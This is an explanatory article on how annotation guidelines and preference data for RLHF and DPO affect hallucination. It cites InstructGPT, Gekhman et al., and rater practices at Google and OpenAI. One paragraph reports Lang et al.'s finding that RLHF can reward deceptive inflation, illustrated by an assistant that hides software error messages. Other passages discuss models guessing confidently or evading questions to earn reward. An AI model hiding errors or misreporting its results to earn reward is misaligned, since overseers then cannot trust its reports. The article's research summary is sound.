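# How annotation guidelines and preference data affect hallucination in AI assistants

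## How rating instructions reach a model's answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistants sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) traces them to several sources, including gaps and errors in the training text, ambiguous prompts, and the prediction task itself, which favours a likely continuation and includes no check on whether it is true.

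Once a model can predict text, its developer pays people to write, compare or score answers, then adjusts the model toward the answers they favour. These raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers) work from annotation guidelines, which are written instructions on what makes one answer better than another and how to settle conflicts, such as between friendliness and accuracy. If the guidelines put tone, length, speed or safety ahead of correctness, or if raters do so out of habit, training can make a model more pleasant but less accurate. It can also produce a model that avoids errors by making few definite claims.

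Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes rating guidelines as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the developer and a data vendor agree on before rating starts. It also counts the collection of rating data among the most opaque parts of the whole process. OpenAI does publish a broader document on how its models should behave, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that the Model Spec covers honesty and factuality as well as personality and style.

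### From guideline to trained model

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions, illustrates its grading with a question that asks how much heat a short ton of coal coke yields, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and one of the sample wrong answers is 28.0. Hardly anyone could pick the right one without a table, which makes the question a useful example to follow through training.

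The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate answers written by raters, called demonstrations. A rater who looks up the figure writes 24.8. Another might write that they don't know and suggest an energy handbook. Training on either reply makes the model more likely to give replies like it, in manner as well as content. Imitating an answer that confidently states only a number may teach the model to sound confident even when it doesn't know the number.

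Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. For InstructGPT, the standard example of this pipeline, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Records of these choices are called preference data. Suppose one answer to the coke question gives 28.0 in a clean sentence with a remark on why coke burns hot, and another gives 24.8 with an untidy aside about checking a table. A rater in a hurry picks the tidy one. The training record then holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Lambert notes that some early projects had raters use an eight-point scale but still reduced their ratings to a binary choice for training.

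Lambert also points out that the preferred answer is often incorrect. A rater only has to judge it better than the other answers shown, all of which may be false.

The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, usually a language model with a modified output layer. Its input is a prompt and an answer, and its output is a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

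where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If both answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Over many comparisons of the same kind, the best-fitting difference is the log odds of the raters' choice. If 70% of raters prefer a confident false figure to an honest "I don't know", the false figure ends up ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

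The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The reward model may well have learned the heating value of coke in earlier training, since it started out as a language model. But the loss goes up whenever it uses that knowledge to rank answers differently from a rater. When a rater misses an error, the reward model therefore learns to treat the error as a merit, or at least not to penalize it, and to reward whatever came with it, such as a clean sentence or a missing caveat.

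Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so preference data contains plenty of disagreement. Random, careless mistakes mostly shrink the differences between scores, so they matter less than mistakes that most raters make in the same direction, which change the winning answer.

In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its supervised version. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts at this stage with no human labels, so every reward came from the reward model. What raters rewarded on one question therefore affects the answers to thousands of questions they never saw. The model is unlikely to repeat the figure 28.0 in many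 other answers, but it might pick up the habit of giving a precise number without a caveat.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains on the same pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

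Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss has the same shape as before, but uses a relative change in probability instead of the score. DPO does not protect against raters' mistakes. Lambert's derivation shows that its gradient gives a pair more weight when the model currently ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the label. So if other examples have already moved the model toward 24.8, the pair in which a rater chose 28.0 gets more weight than an average pair.

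Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result for a model in which the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by that belief. With unlimited comparisons, and when the same events always look the same to the rater, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater. If that behaviour is worse than the truly best behaviour, the system makes raters overestimate its results more than the truly best behaviour would, does worse at the task in order to make a good impression, or both. The paper calls the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In their example, an assistant installs software and hides its error messages, and a rater who assumes that no visible errors means success will reward it.

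The proof fits factual questions well but not perfectly, because it assumes that the system observes everything, whereas a language model, like the rater, may not know the figure for coke. Lang and colleagues also mention an exception that they call unrealistic. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would discount its claims correctly and give sound feedback without observing anything.

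Some subjects allow a more practical solution. Where a program or an answer key can check answers, as in much of mathematics, developers can train on labels of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, or build pairs in which the preferred answer is always the correct one. To label answers to the coke question this way, someone would first have to look up the figure.

### Wrong, unsure or unwilling

A reply of "28.0" to the coke question is a hallucination in the broad sense, a false statement that the model presents as fact. Some people reserve the word for fabrication and call it an honest error when the model repeats a mistake from a printed table or a document the user supplied. The distinction is sensible, but the reply looks the same in both cases, and a grader with an answer key marks both as wrong. Most published hallucination rates include both kinds of error.

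"Probably about 28.0, though I'm not sure" is hedging because it makes a claim and adds a warning. Jackson and colleagues reserve their "not attempted" class for replies that give no answer, so under their rules this reply counts as incorrect. Whether a warning helps the reader depends on calibration, the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right, and a "probably" on every sentence gives the reader no information.

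Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know. In the sample reply from Jackson and colleagues, the model says it isn't certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source. An evasive answer avoids the question whether or not the model knows. For example, it might say that the heat content of coke varies with many factors and that a fuel engineer can advise. A single reply may not show whether the model is abstaining or evading, just as it may not distinguish fabrication from honest error. To find out, one would have to rephrase the question and see whether the model answers 24.8.

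Automatic graders can also mistake vague answers for hallucinations. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well health assistants remember a patient's details, detects refusals by searching for common phrases, such as a statement that the information was not found. A vague reply without any of those phrases would count as a hallucination, even if it contains no false claim.

Written instructions can try to rule out both overclaiming and evasion. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes a user who gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. It treats a flat diagnosis of orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure on standing, as a violation. The preferred answer names the same condition as the typical cause, adds what can bring it on, and says when to see a doctor. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, the violation is saying only that the assistant isn't a licensed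 adviser and can't answer. Raters told only to be careful might well have approved that reply.

### Three ways to compute a hallucination rate

In an invented example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 30% if the denominator is all questions, 43% if it is the 70 questions the model attempted, and 50% if it is the 60 questions the model did not answer correctly.

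All three definitions are in use. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions. It treats the share among attempted questions as a separate figure, which readers should take together with coverage, the proportion of questions attempted. The rate over all questions equals coverage times the error rate on attempted questions, here 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.30. Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, including those with a partly correct answer. *MedMemoryBench* similarly counts refusals as incorrect responses and calculates the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals.

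The choice can change how the models rank. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from AA-Omniscience. The last two are calculated from those rounded figures, and the final column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of correct and wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
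| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about 58% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy, and the gap between their hallucination rates shrinks from 17 points to 6 when the denominator changes. Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest published hallucination rate of the three because it declines to answer so often. When it does answer, it is wrong at least as often as the others. The published rate is more useful for choosing a model that declines when it doesn't have the answer, and the last column is more useful for judging whether to believe an answer it has given.

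Two models that are equally accurate can have different hallucination rates solely because one abstains more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on descriptions of people, places and other entities, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference in 38.80% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of all its responses and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more. Models can also abstain too much, as GPT-oss-20B did when it declined 55.93% of the benchmark's questions.

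No choice of words can also lower the share of wrong answers below a certain minimum. If every attempted answer is either right or wrong, the share of questions answered wrongly equals the share attempted minus the share answered correctly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses this identity to argue that extra computing time cannot help a model that lacks the information, but it applies equally to ratings. A model that can answer at most 40 questions in 100 correctly, and that training has pushed to answer 95, will get at least 55 wrong.

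Three older benchmarks set much of the vocabulary for measuring hallucination. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. It scores replies separately for truth and informativeness, since a model could be perfectly truthful by declining every question. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a long answer, such as a biography, into single claims and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. SimpleQA (OpenAI, 2024) contains short questions, each with a single agreed answer, and sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

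### When a guess pays

A simple mathematical model can illustrate the incentive, though its numbers are invented and no laboratory's actual reward works exactly like this. Suppose the assistant would answer a question correctly with probability $p$, and raters catch a false answer with probability $d$. A correct answer earns 1. A false answer earns 0 if raters catch it and 1 if they don't. A non-answer, whether an honest abstention or an evasion, earns $a$, which is between 0 and 1.

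An answer earns full credit if it is right, or if it is wrong and gets past the rater, so its expected reward is

$$p + (1-p)(1-d) = 1 - d(1-p).$$

Answering pays when this is larger than $a$, which rearranges to

$$p > 1 - \frac{1-a}{d}.$$

If a non-answer earns $a = 0.4$ and raters catch 30% of false answers, the threshold is −1, so answering always has the higher expected score. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.76 on average, compared with 0.40 for admitting ignorance. More generally, whenever raters catch less than $1-a$ of the false answers, even a model that knows nothing scores higher on average by making something up.

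If the credit for non-answers stays at 0.4 but raters catch 90% of wrong answers, the threshold rises to 0.33. The same one-in-five guess is then worth 0.28 on average, less than the 0.4 for an honest abstention. This change requires no new wording in the guidelines, only raters who are better at checking, perhaps because they have more time, permission to search, or some training in the subject.

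Assistants learn to evade questions when guidelines give non-answers too much credit. If raters still catch only 30% of wrong answers but a non-answer earns 0.9, answering scores higher only when the chance of being right is above 0.67. An assistant that would be right six times in ten then does better by declining. Its share of wrong answers over all questions will fall, which looks like progress, but users will lose many correct answers.

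A benchmark that only counts correct answers is the limiting case with $d = 1$ and $a = 0$. The threshold is then zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Jackson and colleagues criticise accuracy-only tests for this reason, and their index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which raises the threshold.

This model leaves out a lot. Guidelines don't set $a$ directly, because reward models learn from comparisons. Its value depends on which responses the non-answer was compared with and how raters felt about it. The assistant doesn't calculate these values either. Training raises the probability of whichever behaviour scored better on average, and the assistant can only adjust that behaviour to $p$ if it has some internal signal of what it knows. Without that signal, it will likely develop a blanket habit of answering or of declining.

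The assumption most likely to mislead is that $d$ is the same for every question. Raters will catch a wrong capital city far more often than a wrong heating value for coke, and the model is also more likely to get the capital right. If non-answers earn a credit of 0.4 and raters catch 90% of errors on familiar facts but only 30% on obscure ones, the ratings would teach a model to say it doesn't know on familiar questions, where it is seldom unsure, and to guess on obscure ones, where it is most likely to be wrong.

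## InstructGPT: helpfulness ranked above truthfulness in training

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but often didn't follow the user's instructions. OpenAI asked the raters who labelled the training data to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and to put helpfulness first when these goals conflicted. For the final evaluation, it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead, "since this is what we really care about" (Ouyang et al.).

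The developers ranked helpfulness first in training because any other order would have forced them to decide when the model should refuse a request, and they left those decisions to later work. They expected different applications to need different refusal rules, and they worried that a model trained to refuse might start turning down innocuous requests. Their example of a conflict is a user who asks for something harmful, which has little to do with factual error, but the ranking also put helpfulness above truthfulness. The instructions to raters therefore favoured a useful answer with a mistake in it over a correct but less useful one.

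### What the evaluation instructions asked for

The instructions OpenAI printed with the paper are for the final evaluation. They define a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead the user. A summary shouldn't include details missing from the original text, and no answer should make up facts or promote conspiracy theories. A vague answer can also break the rule. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't instead of answering "It's not totally clear."

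Even in this version, truthfulness did not always take priority. Raters were to prefer a less truthful answer only if it was much more helpful and just slightly less truthful, and the task was not in a "high stakes" domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

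The question about the heating value of coke shows how much these rules leave to the rater. The answer of 28.0 is about 13% too high, which might count as "slightly" wrong for someone comparing fuels but not for an engineer sizing a furnace, and the rater may not be able to tell from the prompt who is asking. More basically, a rater can't judge how far an answer is from the truth without finding the right figure. The printed instructions include no step for looking it up, so ranking truthfulness first only affects the errors that raters notice.

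### How OpenAI chose its raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, OpenAI had them flag sensitive passages, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and rank several model answers by overall quality, then compared their choices with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on sensitive passages and a score of 6 for the written answers.

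The paper doesn't describe any test of whether candidates could check a fact. The ranking test may have caught some candidates who missed obvious errors, since the researchers presumably ranked false answers lower. But it measured accuracy together with everything else that makes an answer good.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of raters without screening them. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. These models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. So the raters had similar preferences, and a reward model could learn them. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because two raters who both miss an error such as 28.0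 still agree.

### Hallucination and truthfulness in the trained models

The best-known result concerns closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about it, where the answer should contain only information from the input. Raters found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. This was a large improvement over the original model, even though InstructGPT's training ranked helpfulness first.

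Raters can also catch errors most easily in these tasks, because the source text is in front of them. The 21% figure is weak evidence of how often InstructGPT was wrong when it answered from memory, as it would have to with the coke question.

On TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, human graders found that InstructGPT made small but significant gains over GPT-3 in answers that were both truthful and informative. Only the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. An early version of the paper reported that InstructGPT gave such answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues dropped that phrase and thanked two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains.

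With that warning, the automatic scores are useful because the paper also reports them for the supervised model. The table gives the scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| RLHF with some of the original training text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

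Supervised training greatly increased the share of truthful answers but barely increased the share that were both truthful and informative. Nearly half of the supervised model's truthful answers were uninformative. With RLHF, almost every truthful answer was also informative, though the true gap between the two models is probably smaller than the table suggests. For the smallest InstructGPT, the automatic score for truthful and informative answers rose from 19.3% to 28.5%, while the score from human graders fell slightly.

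The prompt also affected truthfulness. When it included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the truthfulness of the large RLHF model trained without the extra text rose to 94.4%, but the share of its answers that were both truthful and informative fell to 58.8%.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the size, weight and density of the cannonball among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward "epistemic humility". They suspect this instruction was partly to blame, because raters may have favoured hedged answers and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation.

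When a question had a false premise, InstructGPT could hedge and still answer falsely. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it first said there was no clear answer, then said some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The evaluation instructions rule out this kind of reply. The developers blamed a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They chose this prompt to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such answers were.

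### Did RLHF make hallucination worse?

The 21% and 41% figures leave out the supervised model, but a bar chart for the same closed-domain tasks shows that it hallucinated less than InstructGPT. Some readers have concluded that RLHF made hallucination worse than it was with supervised training alone.

That reading of the chart is correct, but it is weak evidence about RLHF in general, because the chart averages over three model sizes and covers only tasks in which the model is given a text. The TruthfulQA scores suggest the opposite.

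The chart also doesn't compare one model before and after RLHF, because the two models had different supervised training. The supervised model in the chart was trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The RLHF models started from a different version, trained for only two passes with 10% ordinary training text mixed in.

Answer length could also explain part of the difference. Contractors wrote most of the prompts used for supervised training, and half of the demonstrations for those prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, about a dozen words. A model that imitates such short answers has little opportunity to add unsupported details, whereas RLHF may reward longer answers.

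The InstructGPT paper can't show what effect ranking helpfulness above truthfulness had, because OpenAI trained no version of the model on comparisons that ranked truthfulness first. The models it did compare differ in their demonstrations, training method and number of passes through the data, and the instructions to raters changed during the project. A proper test would have raters compare the same answers under each order of priorities, train a separate reward model on each set of choices, run RLHF with both, and count the false statements. The two sets of choices would differ only where the more helpful answer was also less truthful and the rater noticed. If that was rare, the order may have made little difference.

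Ranking helpfulness above truthfulness could still explain the pattern in the chart. A rater who puts helpfulness first might reward a summary that adds useful background, and training would then teach the model to add more. But raters who like detail would produce the same pattern under either ranking.

### Schulman's argument about demonstrations

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of InstructGPT's developers, argued in an April 2023 lecture that supervised training is one source of hallucination and that RLHF is part of the solution. The technology news site The Decoder reported on the lecture.

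According to Schulman, a language model already stores facts before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning teaches it to turn those facts into answers. Suppose a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*. If the model has already stored that fact, it learns to answer from its stored facts. Suppose another demonstration correctly names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the model has never encountered the film. The model then learns to state a name without a stored fact to support it. Schulman argues that enough examples like this teach a model to make things up.

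Telling raters to be accurate doesn't solve this problem. A conscientious rater who looks up the heating value of coke and writes 24.8 still can't tell whether the model knows the figure. Schulman expected the same problem when the demonstrations come from another model, because a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would copy its confidence without having its knowledge.

Schulman's remedy is to use demonstrations to show a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, and then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Reinforcement learning can do this provided that the model has some internal sense of what it knows, which Schulman thought it did, at least for simple questions.

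He acknowledged three obstacles: the limits of ranking data, raters who lack the information to verify a claim, and long answers that mix true and false statements. He said RLHF as practised then rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". His lecture is consistent with the bar chart because he was describing what reinforcement learning could do with a better reward than InstructGPT had.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

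In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument about demonstrations in a controlled experiment. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions made from a database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

The researchers first had to test which facts the model could already produce. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. From each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. For example, when the question was where Benedict is located, the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County. They sorted the known facts by how reliably the model produced them.

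They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized training sets with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions. They stopped some runs when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and continued others for 50 passes, until the model had learned every example.

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, after 50 passes |
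|---|---|---|
| Known, and always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Known, and sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

All the answers in the training data were true, but training on unknown facts still did damage late in the run. The model learned these facts much more slowly than known ones, so it had absorbed few of them if training stopped early. When trained on unknown facts alone, it could still answer 95.6% of the test questions that it had reliably got right before fine-tuning if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

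Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear formula for test accuracy in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. Learning all the unknown facts in a set that is half known and half unknown lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training, though with a smaller coefficient of −3.0. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers it had no basis for.

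They also replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

The study used a single model and one-line answers, so it doesn't show how much damage ordinary demonstrations do. But it casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to train its supervised models for 16 passes over the data. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the models began to overfit after one pass, but continued because the reward model's scores and human preference ratings kept improving. If the demonstrations contained facts GPT-3 hadn't already learned, the extra passes gave it time to learn them. A developer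 who uses raters' preferences to decide when to stop training could easily miss a loss of accuracy.

### A different explanation in 2026

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models: Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen 2.5. It counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. In the smallest model, accuracy on such questions peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy held steady.

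But they doubt that fine-tuning simply teaches the model to answer without knowing. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the explanation were right, both kinds should do similar harm. With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names and by 0 to 4 points when they had codes.

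They attribute this to interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, so an update that moves Bergadena towards "Greece" also moves Milan towards "Greece", in proportion to the similarity of the two representations. In a run with 10,000 facts, the loss rose step by step with that similarity, from 2.1 points for random codes to 10.3 points for the most name-like places.

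This is good evidence that interference destroys existing knowledge, but it doesn't settle Schulman's point, which was mainly about what a model does when it *hasn't* learned the answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had learned. A model might also learn to make up answers about strange codes without doing the same for real cities. The "I don't know" experiment is closer to Schulman's question, and shows that the answers in the demonstrations strongly affect whether a model declines to answer.

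The newer study also suggests easier remedies than asking raters to guess which facts a model has already learned. One adds a penalty that keeps the model's answers close to those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model could still learn the new facts. Another updates only the model's attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. This also protected old knowledge, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

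Kaplan and colleagues then tried more realistic data, 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. An automatic judge preferred the small Qwen model's answers to a reference 38.8% of the time before ordinary fine-tuning and 50.5% of the time after. The model's accuracy on facts it had known fell from 82.0% to 79.5% by the end of training. This loss is much smaller than in the artificial test, but a developer tracking only the preference score would have missed it.

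### Instructions without truthfulness

Other developers borrowed from OpenAI's guidelines and sometimes left truthfulness out. Lambert (2023) wrote *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, a short guide for raters, in June while he was at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. He based it partly on the InstructGPT instructions. Raters saw a prompt and two answers, and moved a slider from 1 to 8 to show which answer was more helpful, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful".

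The guide lists two faults to check for: answers that promise to do the task without doing it, and answers that turn into an imaginary conversation between a human and an AI. Lambert also asks raters to watch for answers that break off mid-sentence. The list doesn't include factual errors, and the guide drops OpenAI's exception for high-stakes subjects.

The nearest thing to a factual check in the instructions is a request that raters do "some light research" on unfamiliar topics or skip the task. This would help a rater who has never heard of coke as a fuel, but not one who thinks they know the subject and misremembers the number. Because raters can skip tasks, the prompts they find hardest to judge are also the most likely to drop out of the data, and the reward model then scores answers on those subjects using what it learned from easier ones.

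## Google and OpenAI: what contractors were told about checking facts

Google also expected no more than light research from the people who rated Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Alba (2023), reporting for Bloomberg in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, drew on internal documents and interviews with six of these contractors. Thousands of workers at outside firms such as Appen and Accenture reviewed Bard's answers, some for as little as $14 an hour. They had minimal training and sometimes only three minutes to audit an answer.

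### Bard: a quick search against a deadline

The raters used six-point guidelines to judge whether an answer was helpful, considering qualities such as how specific, current and coherent it was. They also had to check that it contained nothing inaccurate, deceptive or misleading. Google asked them to base this check on their "current knowledge or quick web search". For helpfulness ratings, it added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

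A rater who thought to check the heating value of coke could probably find it with a quick search, if the answer made no other claims. But within the deadline, raters also had to read the prompt and the answer and apply instructions that Alba calls convoluted. Raters with no special expertise assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, which may have exceptions that a quick search would miss. Three minutes was the shortest deadline, and other tasks may have allowed much more. Wen and colleagues have since tested the effect of limited time in a controlled experiment.

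In its guidelines, Google used a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" to show raters how to weigh an error. The answer dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983, but it came out in 1988. Google called the date "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question.

This is a defensible way to rate helpfulness. An answer with the wrong year can still tell someone who Jackson was, and raters who penalized every slip might prefer answers with hardly any detail. But it means that how much an error matters depends on what the user asked, and 1983 is a completely wrong answer if the question is when *Moonwalker* came out.

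Long answers consist largely of details like these. A rater might consider each of ten wrong dates minor, but FActScore, which checks claims one by one, would count all ten as errors. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Bloomberg she expected Google's approach to worsen the problem of details that look correct but aren't, though she had no measurements of Bard to support this prediction.

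In another of Alba's examples, a prompt asked for the best words to make from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The model gave 43 suggestions, starting with "wagon" and then repeating "WOKE" 42 times. "Woke" can be made from those letters, but "wagon" can't because there is no n. A rater in a hurry could mark the answer down for the obvious repetition without noticing that the first word was wrong.

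Google's guidelines asked raters to do some checking, though the deadlines may have made it hard. Raters often had to decide whether an answer contained evidence that someone could verify, and one example in the instructions covered how to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not comment. Stackhouse was in a labour dispute with his employer at the time, so some caution about his account is reasonable, but the three-minute deadline comes from the documents.

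Accenture's workers also wrote answers for Bard, from Shakespearean poems about dragons to debugged computer code, and had to submit as many as they could each day. If the same pressure applied to factual prompts, they had little time to look anything up, and hurried writing introduces mistakes. Even a correct demonstration can be a problem, as Schulman argued, because it can teach a model to state facts it hasn't learned.

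Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating something else, such as tone or presentation. This fits at least one case in the article, where a rater at Appen compared the helpfulness and relevance of two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. It also fits the wording of the guidelines, since the sentence about rigorous fact checks concerns helpfulness.

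It can't be the whole explanation, because the same guidelines told raters to make sure answers weren't inaccurate. The raters also said they didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went, and they could contact Google only through a comment box on each task. So even if Google wanted a score for tone alone, some raters may have marked an answer down for a factual error they happened to notice.

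### Gemini: questions outside the rater's field

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, supplied raters for Gemini. Until December 2024, they could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Google then ended this option, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. Under the new rule, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They had to rate the parts of the prompt they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field.

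According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could still skip a task in two cases: if the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful and they needed to give special consent to evaluate it.

One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified. But if no such person gets the task, skipping only removes hard questions from the data, which was also a weakness of Lambert's instructions at Hugging Face. The new rule may have given Google ratings on more subjects, but from people who knew less about them.

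The harm from such a change depends on how the developer uses the notes. In an invented example, one rater in five knows enough about fuels to prefer the correct answer, 24.8, to 28.0 in 90% of comparisons, and the others choose at random. If only the experts rate the two answers, a reward model that fits their choices scores the correct answer 2.2 points higher. If everyone rates them and the developer ignores the notes, raters choose the correct answer in only 58% of comparisons and its lead shrinks to 0.3 points. If the non-experts choose 28.0 in 60% of comparisons because that answer is tidier, the lead disappears. A developer who used the non-experts' ratings only to judge formatting could keep the full 2.2-point lead for accuracy.

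A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording needn't affect Gemini's accuracy because raters would assess only the parts they understood. Someone with no expertise in a subject could still comment on formatting, for example. This is reasonable if raters score format and content separately. But if they give one overall score, the parts they understand determine the score for the whole answer, including claims they couldn't judge. According to Techzine, the qualities Gemini's raters assessed included truthfulness.

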